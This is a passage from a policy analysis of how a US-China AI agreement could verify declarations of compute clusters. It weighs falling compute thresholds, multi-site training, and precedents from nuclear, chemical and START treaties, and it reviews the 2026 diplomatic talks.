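Whistleblowers would need a safe way to report. Scher and colleagues propose anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and a ban on retaliation. The government that the whistleblower had accused would be responsible for enforcing the ban inside China, so asylum is probably the most valuable of the three. Baker and colleagues also propose regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer could not simply cut off contact. A technician could then mention a second, undeclared site without seeking out a foreign official.

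Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody intends to reveal one. Inspectors could ask several employees the same narrow questions, such as where they worked last year, and compare their answers. Beijing would have to agree to the interviews and would probably want its own officials in the room, which would make people less willing to talk. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors track where leading AI researchers work. They estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. If twenty well-known engineers left Alibaba and stopped publishing, an intelligence agency would want to investigate.

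National intelligence is the only one of the three layers that doesn't depend on Beijing's consent or on a volunteer. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government that learns of a cluster from a spy may be unable to reveal its evidence without exposing the source, and would then need an inspection to produce evidence it could share.

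Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each had a 60 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 94 per cent. Baker and colleagues argue that hiding a cluster from one method can make it easier to find by another, because concealment takes extra work and involves more people who might talk. In a secret military project, however, the methods might fail together, because secrecy would keep out journalists and inspectors and restrict the staff to people the state trusted. The chance that at least one method would succeed could then be much closer to 60 per cent than to 94.

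## How long a fixed size threshold stays useful

The clusters that inspectors need to find will get smaller. A threshold of 29,000 H100e covers clusters that can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. But because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data, developers need less compute each year to train an equally capable model. A threshold that covers every cluster able to produce a dangerous model in December 2026 may miss most such clusters by December 2028.

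### How fast the requirement falls

For some years the usual estimate was that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes this estimate to a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer could match today's 29,000-H100e run with about 9,700 H100e in one year and 3,200 in two. The requirement would fall below 10,000 H100e, roughly the smallest cluster that analysts can reliably find from above, in just under 12 months. A cluster of Ascend 910Cs would stay visible for about 18 months, because it draws more power for the same arithmetic.

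Newer estimates cover a much wider range. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6× a year when training data and model size stay fixed. Tadepalli pools four estimates into about 2.5×, though half the weight is on the falling price of running models rather than on training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) yields 6×, and two others yield 10× and 20×. Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is now 10×, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. One calculation in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 60×.

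| Fall in compute per year | Source | H100e needed after one year | After two years | Time to reach 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 18,000 | 11,000 | 27 months |
| 2.5× | Tadepalli | 12,000 | 4,600 | 14 months |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 9,700 | 3,200 | 12 months |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4,800 | 810 | 7 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 2,900 | 290 | 6 months |
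| 60× | MIRI | 480 | 8 | 3 months |

These rates are so uncertain partly because researchers have few models to work with. A common method is to pick a level of ability and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it fell across successive models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 240-million-fold improvement. Agreement between sources can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive and another is based on the price of running models.

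Some of the measured progress may not lower the requirement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements reduced compute by less than 10×, whereas Ho's 2024 figures imply a 22,000× reduction between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they can explain to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute as training runs get larger, but developers already use them, so neither will further reduce the compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model. Tadepalli puts the gains that don't depend on scale at about 2.6× over eleven years. At that pace, the requirement would take about twelve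 years to fall to 10,000 H100e.

Twelve years is almost certainly too long. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23. They also did not test better data, which Ho thinks accounts for most of the progress. Developers now filter their training text heavily and often train new models on the output of older ones (distillation). In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the older model's ability and needed 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation is better for catching up with an existing model than for surpassing it, so it matters most for a country that is behind. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

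An agreement could change the rate of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if compute stopped growing, progress that depends on scale could stall, or researchers could turn to making better use of small runs. A cap would give them a strong reason to focus on small runs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. If such restrictions slowed progress from 3× to 1.5× a year, the requirement would take 32 months, rather than 12, to fall to 10,000 H100e.

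Negotiators who care about a particular dangerous ability should probably plan for something closer to 10× than 3×. Lowering a threshold too late leaves dangerous clusters undeclared, which is worse than the unnecessary inspections that result from lowering it too soon.

### Why a frontier threshold may rise

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given ability, and the performance effect lets every developer do more with the compute it already has. If a new method cuts compute requirements to a third, a company with 10,000 H100e can do what used to take 30,000, and a company with 100,000 can do what used to take 300,000. The company with the most compute therefore tends to reach new abilities first, unless performance on the task has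 a ceiling. In handwriting recognition, for example, programs have read digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves little room to improve.

An agreement concerned only with the frontier can therefore raise its threshold over time. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold of 29,000 H100e would rise to 145,000 in December 2027 and 725,000 a year later. The VNET campus, which should have 388,000 H100e by late 2027, would be on China's list that December but would drop off a year later unless it nearly doubled in size. By December 2028, the threshold would be more than 200 times the 3,200 H100e needed to match today's 10^26 FLOP run, if the compute needed falls threefold each year. Before agreeing on any adjustment, the parties would have to decide whether the threshold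 should track the frontier or continue to cover clusters that can match today's run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes advice to raise the EU AI Act's threshold for models with systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and to review it periodically. The Act allows the threshold to change but contains no formula for changing it. A formula based on 5× growth would be risky because the largest runs don't grow every year. For example, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It would be safer to set the threshold each year from the largest runs developers have disclosed.

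A frontier threshold would give governments only a short warning. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, a slightly longer gap than in October 2025. The leaders are staying ahead, as the performance effect predicts, but a government that learned of a dangerous ability from a frontier developer might have only about four months to prepare before others had it too.

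### Reinforcement learning, experiments and agents

One long run on one cluster no longer accounts for most of the work of making a model, so a rule about training clusters is less informative than it was. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Compute spending on R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
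|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Final training runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Even so, a developer could do most of its research on clusters below the declaration threshold and use a larger one only for the final run.

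The final run is also changing. It used to consist mostly of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Toby Ord writes in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* that the growth of pre-training stalled and that developers have turned to reinforcement learning since late 2024. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute major recent gains to developers using more compute for this stage.

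Much of that compute goes to generating the attempts, which is inference and needs no fast links. The chips can therefore be in different buildings or cities, sending back finished attempts and occasionally receiving an updated model. A project using 30,000 H100e might have only 10,000 in its closely networked cluster. If a cluster is defined by its network links, the project would fall well below a threshold of 29,000.

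Developers and their customers also use a growing amount of compute to run agents, which are copies of a model that work through long tasks with little supervision. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer answers, so users must pay for more inference to benefit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of a given ability falls quickly and that the evidence on reinforcement learning is limited. Either way, what a country can do with AI depends partly on how many agents it can run, which a list of training clusters doesn't show.

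Agents that do AI research could also speed up algorithmic progress. Tadepalli models whether such progress could keep accelerating without more chips or staff. For that to happen, each doubling of research effort has to more than double both the work agents can do with the same compute and the limit that human-only tasks place on research. The central estimates of these two returns are 1.07 and 3.45, and each has to exceed 1. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability that the acceleration will happen. If it did happen, a treaty that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage each year could quickly fall behind. The agents driving the acceleration might also be running on clusters that nobody had to declare.

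### Training across several sites

Even pre-training no longer has to happen in one place. Developers can put a copy of the model at each site and train each copy on different data. The sites then have to exchange and combine the changes to the model's parameters (its internal numbers), so every copy learns from all the data.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, determines how well this works. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a full exchange is 200 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link, common inside data centres, could carry that in 4 seconds, but a 1-gigabit internet connection would need 27 minutes. Developers traditionally exchange after every training step, so over the slower link the chips would be idle nearly all the time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that reduce this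 traffic, often by as much as 500×, mainly by exchanging less often. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the compute.

Large companies already train models across more than one data centre. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between sites are not public. Companies do this because it is hard to get enough power for a frontier run in one place. Start-ups have trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the largest published run by 2026 using methods that send little data between sites was Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about an eighth of DeepSeek-R1's training compute and a two-hundredth of 10^26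 FLOP. Rahman concludes that a determined developer will be able to evade cluster-size rules unless governments also track chips and use other means of detection.

Multi-site training doesn't reduce the total number of chips a developer needs, and usually increases it. The first problem for a Chinese declaration may come from companies that follow the rules. A company with three campuses of 20,000 H100e each could legally leave all of them off the list, then connect them for a run twice as large as the one the threshold was meant to cover.

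### How the rule could adapt

| Response | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Algorithmic progress | Work spread over many sites |
| Add up each owner's chips | Multi-site training, experiments, agents | Small owners, hidden ownership |
| Limit memory in unmonitored clusters | Large models trained on scattered small clusters | Small, efficient models |
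| Move to a full inventory | All of these, if the count is accurate | Smuggled chips, errors in the count |

Lowering the threshold is the simplest response. If the parties reviewed it once a year, they would have to set it low enough for the end of the year, which at 3× means starting at about 9,700 H100e instead of 29,000. On the earlier rough guesses, the number of clusters China declares would rise from about twenty to about 120 as the threshold fell to 2,900. Beijing could still compile the list, since its own surveys reach much smaller sites, but Washington would have little chance of using satellite images to spot an omission.

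Under aggregation by owner, any organisation whose chips exceed the threshold in total would have to declare all its clusters, however small. The company with three campuses would have to list all three. An organisation's total can be very large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world had about 22 million H100e, OpenAI used 2.2 to 3.3 million, about as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* tracks the largest developers' compute use through similar outside estimates, which another government could compare with a declaration.

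China's state-owned companies would make such a rule hard to write. If negotiators traced ownership to the top, the Chinese state would count as one owner and have to declare every chip held by its telecom operators, universities and laboratories. If they stopped at the individual company, a ministry could divide a project among ten companies. It would be better to apply the rule to the organisation that directs the work, which would also cover rented chips. But Ansari points out that a cloud provider's records don't show what its customers rent elsewhere, so someone would have to combine several providers' reports. No version of the rule would cover an independent laboratory with 3,200 H100e once that was enough to train a dangerous model.

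Barnett suggests that a memory limit on unmonitored clusters might be enough to deal with multi-site training, and would lower the permitted cluster size only if it wasn't. A model has to fit in the memory of the chips training it, so a group of chips with little memory can hold only a small model or a small part of a large one. A memory limit would also restrict the H20 more than an H100e limit would, because the H20 has a lot of memory for its H100e value. But small models are becoming more capable, so the memory limit would also have to fall over time. Inspectors would also need to know which small clusters exist, and a largest-cluster declaration doesn't list them.

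For chips that inspectors can visit, Scher and Thiergart propose restricting the connections instead. A group of 128 chips, for example, could keep its fast internal links but have an external link just wide enough for text. It could still serve users but would be of little use in a training run with other groups. Inspectors would not need to see any code. The restriction would become less effective as multi-site training came to need less traffic.

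When the threshold changes, the parties could apply the new figure to a full inventory without counting the chips again, but the inventory would need to be much more accurate. The permissible error shrinks with the size of the cluster that matters, from about 14,500 H100e today to 1,600 once that cluster has 3,200. The error of 19,000 H100e that might remain after an audit of company books could then hide about six such clusters.

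An inventory also has to be ready before the threshold falls too far. Even if a registry took only a year to set up, at 3× a year the important clusters would start to become too small for satellites to find reliably at about the time it was finished, and at 10× a year this would happen within six months. Parties that expect to need an inventory later would therefore have to start registering chips when they sign the agreement, even if they declare only their largest clusters at first.

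## Staged agreements and what past treaties counted

Arms control has usually grown in stages. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in the SALT I agreement of 1972. Each monitored the other with its own satellites. They agreed on a shared database of weapons in SALT II in 1979, and on inspections of each other's missile bases in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. An agreement that began with China's largest clusters and later moved to a full inventory would follow a similar path.

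The main treaties differ in what they made states count.

| Regime | What states count | What they can leave out | Nearest standard for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | All nuclear material in peaceful use | The arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers | Complete inventory |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Every chemical weapon, and industrial chemicals above set quantities | Small-scale industrial production | Inventory for weapons, threshold for industry |
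| START I | Missiles, their launchers, and bombers | Warheads in storage | Largest-cluster declaration |

### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from 1972, works much like the stock account for chips. A state reports all its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the amounts they measure with the amounts recorded in the account. The IAEA calls any gap "material unaccounted for".

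Inspectors look for gaps larger than a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. Gaps of this size are hard to detect at a large plant. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent in the plutonium account of a plant that reprocesses spent fuel. At full capacity, Japan's Rokkasho plant would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so the uncertainty would be about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA compensates with seals, cameras and frequent checks. Public estimates of China's legal and domestic chips have a similar problem, with an uncertainty of about ten frontier-scale clusters. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers instead of sampling a liquid.

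Iraq's declared nuclear material repeatedly passed inspection in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country, and they found that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors had visited for years. The safeguards agreement already required Iraq to declare everything, but routine inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared facilities. A Chinese promise to declare every AI accelerator would have the same weakness if inspectors could visit only declared sites.

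The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it also report uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can enter any of those buildings with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if already on site, and can test dust for traces of secret work. An equivalent agreement for chips would require reports from memory makers, packaging plants and server factories, and would let inspectors enter any hall on a declared campus.

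South Africa is the best precedent for reconstructing an opening stock. It joined the treaty in 1991, after secretly building and then dismantling six nuclear weapons. The IAEA's members asked the agency to check that South Africa had declared all its enriched uranium. Inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much it could have produced, then compared the estimate with the declaration. In 1993 the IAEA reported that the two were consistent, given the uncertainties.

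The inspectors in South Africa had advantages they would lack in China. All of the country's weapons-grade uranium had come from one pilot plant, which had already closed. The government had given up the programme and let inspectors go almost anywhere. North Korea cooperated less. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the IAEA's samples indicated several. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty.

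Chips don't carry physical traces like those in the North Korean samples, so an accelerator used last year for a forbidden training run looks the same as one that served a chatbot. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also changes little over time, so the IAEA has not had to keep shrinking its significant quantity, whereas a threshold of 29,000 H100e could have to fall to 9,700 within a year. Neither the United States nor China has ever accepted full safeguards. As recognised nuclear powers, they choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection.

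### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines an inventory with reporting thresholds. Each member had 30 days after joining to declare every chemical weapon it held, with quantities and locations, and every production plant it had operated since 1946. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared production plants. For ordinary industry, the convention's Verification Annex sets quantities below which a company has nothing to report.

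| Chemical | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Most weapon precursors with limited civilian use, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Toxic chemicals in wide industrial use, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

For the first two groups, the threshold for inspection is higher than the threshold for declaration. A compute agreement could do the same, requiring declarations from 2,900 H100e and routine inspections from 29,000 H100e. Based on the earlier rough guesses, China would then declare about 120 clusters, and inspectors would routinely visit about 20 of them. If smaller clusters later became dangerous, inspectors could start from the declarations for the other 100 or so.

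The convention also has the most detailed rules for protecting secrets during an inspection, called "managed access". The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present. It can also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. These methods suit inspections that only count the H20s in a hall. They would be less useful for checking what the H20s were computing, because the host may log off the computers that hold that information.

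A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This rule is much stronger than the MIRI draft's, under which China could veto an inspection of its own site. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so a strong inspection right may do little if governments are unwilling to use it.

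Some declarations under the convention were incomplete for years, even though it requires members to declare everything. Libya declared its stock in 2004, and a new government found more in 2011. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013, then had to amend its declaration repeatedly as inspectors found gaps.

Governments also declared the locations of chemical weapons they were going to destroy, whereas China would be revealing the locations of chips it meant to keep using. The industrial thresholds are a closer match, though a chemical plant is much harder to move than a rack of servers.

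### START

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Satellite images can show missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads are inside a missile. The treaty therefore counted each missile or bomber as carrying a number of warheads agreed for its type. For example, most American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads each, although they could carry up to 20.

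Negotiators could do the same for accelerators by agreeing on an H100e value for each model, without settling whether an Ascend 910C performs as Huawei claims. The values would only need to be accurate enough that neither side gained much by switching to an undervalued chip.

The two sides exchanged full data every six months and told each other when missiles moved between sites. The successor treaty, New START, gave every missile and bomber an identifier that inspectors could read. The United States and Russia had sent each other more than 25,000 notifications under it by early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. Large clusters would be easy to track this way, because China has perhaps a few dozen. But a full inventory would list about 4.4 million chips, excluding smuggled ones, or nearly 3,000 times START I's limit on deployed missiles and bombers.

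START I let both countries store as many warheads as they liked. They could accept this because a stored warhead needs a missile or bomber to deliver it, and these take years to build. A largest-cluster declaration similarly leaves out stored chips, but with less justification, since a state with a finished data hall could install them in about three months.

Missiles are also much larger than accelerators, which fit in a backpack. Scher and colleagues describe how the INF Treaty let inspectors stay at a missile factory's gates for 13 years and weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors at Huawei's packaging plants would have to check people and parcels, or reconcile each plant's output with the parts delivered to it.

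The armed forces controlled the weapons that START covered, so each government could compile its declaration from its own records. Private companies own most American accelerators and many Chinese ones, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is the better guide. It shows how slowly governments can act when companies have to report. The convention took effect in April 1997, Congress passed the law to implement it in October 1998, and American chemical companies did not have to file their declarations until 2000.

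### MIRI's stages

Scher and colleagues describe a path from today's situation to their full agreement. They present it as one hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. The first four of its six stages concern compute.

| Stage | What the two governments do | What they reveal about compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and start tracking chips at home | Limited figures from that tracking |
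| 2 | Set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports every year, and give notice of large training runs | Locations and capacities of data centres, and the hardware behind the most consequential AI systems |
| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways to monitor chip use | Whatever the tests require |
| 4 | Bring the full agreement into force | A register of every cluster above 16 H100e |

The second stage is close to a largest-cluster declaration, but without inspections or limits on training. The reports would leave out model weights and algorithms. Other countries could begin by voluntarily disclosing how many data centres they have above an agreed size.

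Putting disclosure before limits lets each government compare the other's report with its own satellite images while little depends on the result. If China's first report omitted the VNET campus, American officials could ask about it without accusing Beijing of breaking a treaty. Both governments could also correct honest mistakes and agree on definitions before either had to give anything up.

But a government that expects limits later has a reason to understate its compute now. If it leaves a cluster out of the early reports, it will find it harder to declare that cluster later without admitting that those reports were false. An accurate early report on the VNET campus, which everyone can see, would also be weak evidence that the government would declare a hidden cluster. A second-stage report would be more useful if it included production figures or serial numbers that inspectors could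 check later, even if nobody outside China could read them at first.

### Testing the registration timetable

Once the agreement took effect, its members would register clusters from largest to smallest. Scher and colleagues favor this order because large clusters can reach a forbidden amount of training fastest, they are easiest to find, and relatively few of them contain the vast majority of chips.

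The deadlines closely follow the time a cluster needs to perform 10^24 FLOP, the most the draft allows in one training run. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 achieves 10^15 FLOP/s, half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The table shows these times for the smallest and largest cluster in each group.

| Clusters to register | Deadline | Smallest reaches 10^24 FLOP in | Largest reaches it in |
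|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 hours, for 100,000 H100e |
| 1,000 to 10,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 to 1,000 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 to 100 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years | 117 days |

The timetable works for the smallest cluster in each group but not for the largest. A cluster of 9,000 H100e would have until day 10 to register, long enough to finish seven runs of 10^24 FLOP. Even with 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent of peak speed, which would make every time in the table two and a half times as long, the same cluster could finish three runs by day 10.

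To register every cluster before it could finish a run, the parties would need to register all clusters above 1,000 H100e by day 1, those above 100 by about day 12, and those above 16 by about day 117. Article V of the treaty text in the same draft is close to the last of those dates, giving each country 120 days to locate, register and consolidate all its clusters above 16 H100e. This conflicts with the two years in the appendix.

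However, a few late registrations would do little damage. Training above the limit would be illegal from the start, and a company could have finished the same run legally the week before. DeepSeek-R1 used four times as much compute. The greater danger is a cluster that never appears on the register and can keep training for years.

Meeting the first deadline depends on preparation. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect, so the search for them would be finished by "day 1". China is well placed to do this, because its own surveys already cover computing centres well below that size. Inspectors would also have to be ready to travel to several dozen Chinese sites, and many more American ones, on the same day.

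Smaller clusters would take more work to register. If a tenth of the 1.8 million H100e inside China were in clusters of about 100, officials would have to register about 1,800 clusters between day 10 and day 100, or 20 a day. The draft also requires owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e to move their chips into monitored buildings. Moving a university's servers would require 14 days' notice, approval from the agreement's technical body, and space in another data centre. Two years seems more realistic than 120 days for the smallest clusters.

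The claim that a few sites hold most chips may also be less true of China. Scher and colleagues base it on a statistical curve fitted to worldwide data on AI supercomputers. The five known Chinese sites hold only about a fifth of the country's compute, and smuggled chips seem to be mostly in smaller clusters. If half of China's 1.8 million H100e were in clusters below 10,000, 900,000 H100e would still be unregistered after the first day.

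Scher and colleagues acknowledge that staging gives states more opportunities to hide chips. They would send staff to the largest data centres on the first day to stop anyone removing hardware, and watch from the air. A state that planned to cheat would more likely move its chips during the months of negotiation, when nobody had the right to stop it. Customs, production and sales records from that period would therefore matter more than the speed of registration.

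### What each government would fear to reveal

A potential enemy could use a declaration to target the declared sites. Scher and colleagues give Beijing some reason to worry about this, because they count it as a benefit that concentrated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". The parties to START I dealt with a similar fear by putting the coordinates and site plans of weapons in a classified agreement. Confidentiality would protect China less, since the other party is the country Beijing worries about. But declaring the coordinates of a campus that already appears in satellite images would reveal almost nothing new. An inventory would be more dangerous because it would also identify small sites that American intelligence may not know about, including military ones unless the agreement exempted them.

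Disclosure is also permanent. The MIRI draft lets a member withdraw after a year's notice, but the other members would keep its lists. A government that doubts the agreement will last might prefer to reveal only what its rivals can already see.

China's second fear is that Washington would use the information to tighten its export controls. According to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China built up its own industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". An inventory would show whether he was right. American officials would learn that their controls were working if China had fewer working chips than they believed, and might add new controls if it had more. Companies with smuggled chips would face a more direct risk of sanctions unless the agreement included an amnesty.

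Companies in both countries would also worry about commercial secrets. Competitors can estimate fairly well how large a developer's next model could be from the size of its cluster. A cloud provider's list of reserved clusters reveals its customers, and Huawei's production figures would help Nvidia as well as the US government. A largest-cluster declaration would expose a few large companies, most of which already face close outside scrutiny, while an inventory would also expose hundreds or thousands of smaller ones.

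The United States would have to disclose much more than China. By King's estimate, American cloud companies have about 16 million H100e, some of it abroad, while China has about 1.8 million within its borders. This would make the American inventory harder to verify. Inspectors can tolerate an error of about 14,500 H100e, which is 0.8 per cent of China's stock but only 0.09 per cent of the American one. An American inventory accurate to 1 per cent would be a considerable achievement, but its margin of error could still hide five frontier-scale clusters.

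Beijing could therefore reasonably demand stricter checks in the United States than it accepted at home. Congress has resisted even equal treatment in the past. Its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If each government could refuse compute inspections on similar grounds, either could keep inspectors out of the sites that mattered most.

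The difference in size would also give China more reason to suspect the United States of hiding chips, because a small percentage of the American stock is a large number of chips by Chinese standards. An American largest-cluster declaration would be longer than China's but still manageable, and most of the sites on it would already be publicly known.

### Where diplomacy stands

The US and Chinese governments have not publicly discussed compute declarations. They have set up a dialogue that could eventually include the subject, though the US government has been wary of expanding it.

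China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries discussed AI alongside trade before the September summit in Washington. At the summit they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

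The agreement left important details open. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an "incident". Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That attitude would make it hard to win support in Washington for an international inspectorate. A bilateral arrangement like START, in which each side inspects the other, might meet less resistance.

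Before the next exchange, due in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

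The next day, Bessent announced the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for cooperation on AI safety but not the military agreement. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentions chip counts, data-centre lists or inspections.

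The military agreement resembles part of the first of MIRI's stages, and the incident channel resembles part of the second. Nothing yet corresponds to the exchange of data on compute. The restrictions on chips and remote access that Washington announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting may make such an exchange less likely. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the restrictions among the threats to the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

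Chinese officials have welcomed the talks but have not taken a public position on verifying compute. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations more durable.

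China's record on arms control is mixed. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and admits international inspectors to its chemical plants. It has also long supported adding binding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States rejected in 2001. But in July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. It has also refused to join American and Russian nuclear limits because its arsenal is much smaller, and it argues that transparency should take account of differences between countries. China is also behind the United States in compute, so it might use the same argument against a full inventory.

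Some Chinese scholars are already working on verification with foreign colleagues. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks, and they also examine its limits. Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, two Chinese specialists in international relations, co-wrote the paper. It appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting and does not commit either government, but it shows that experts from both countries can discuss verification in public.
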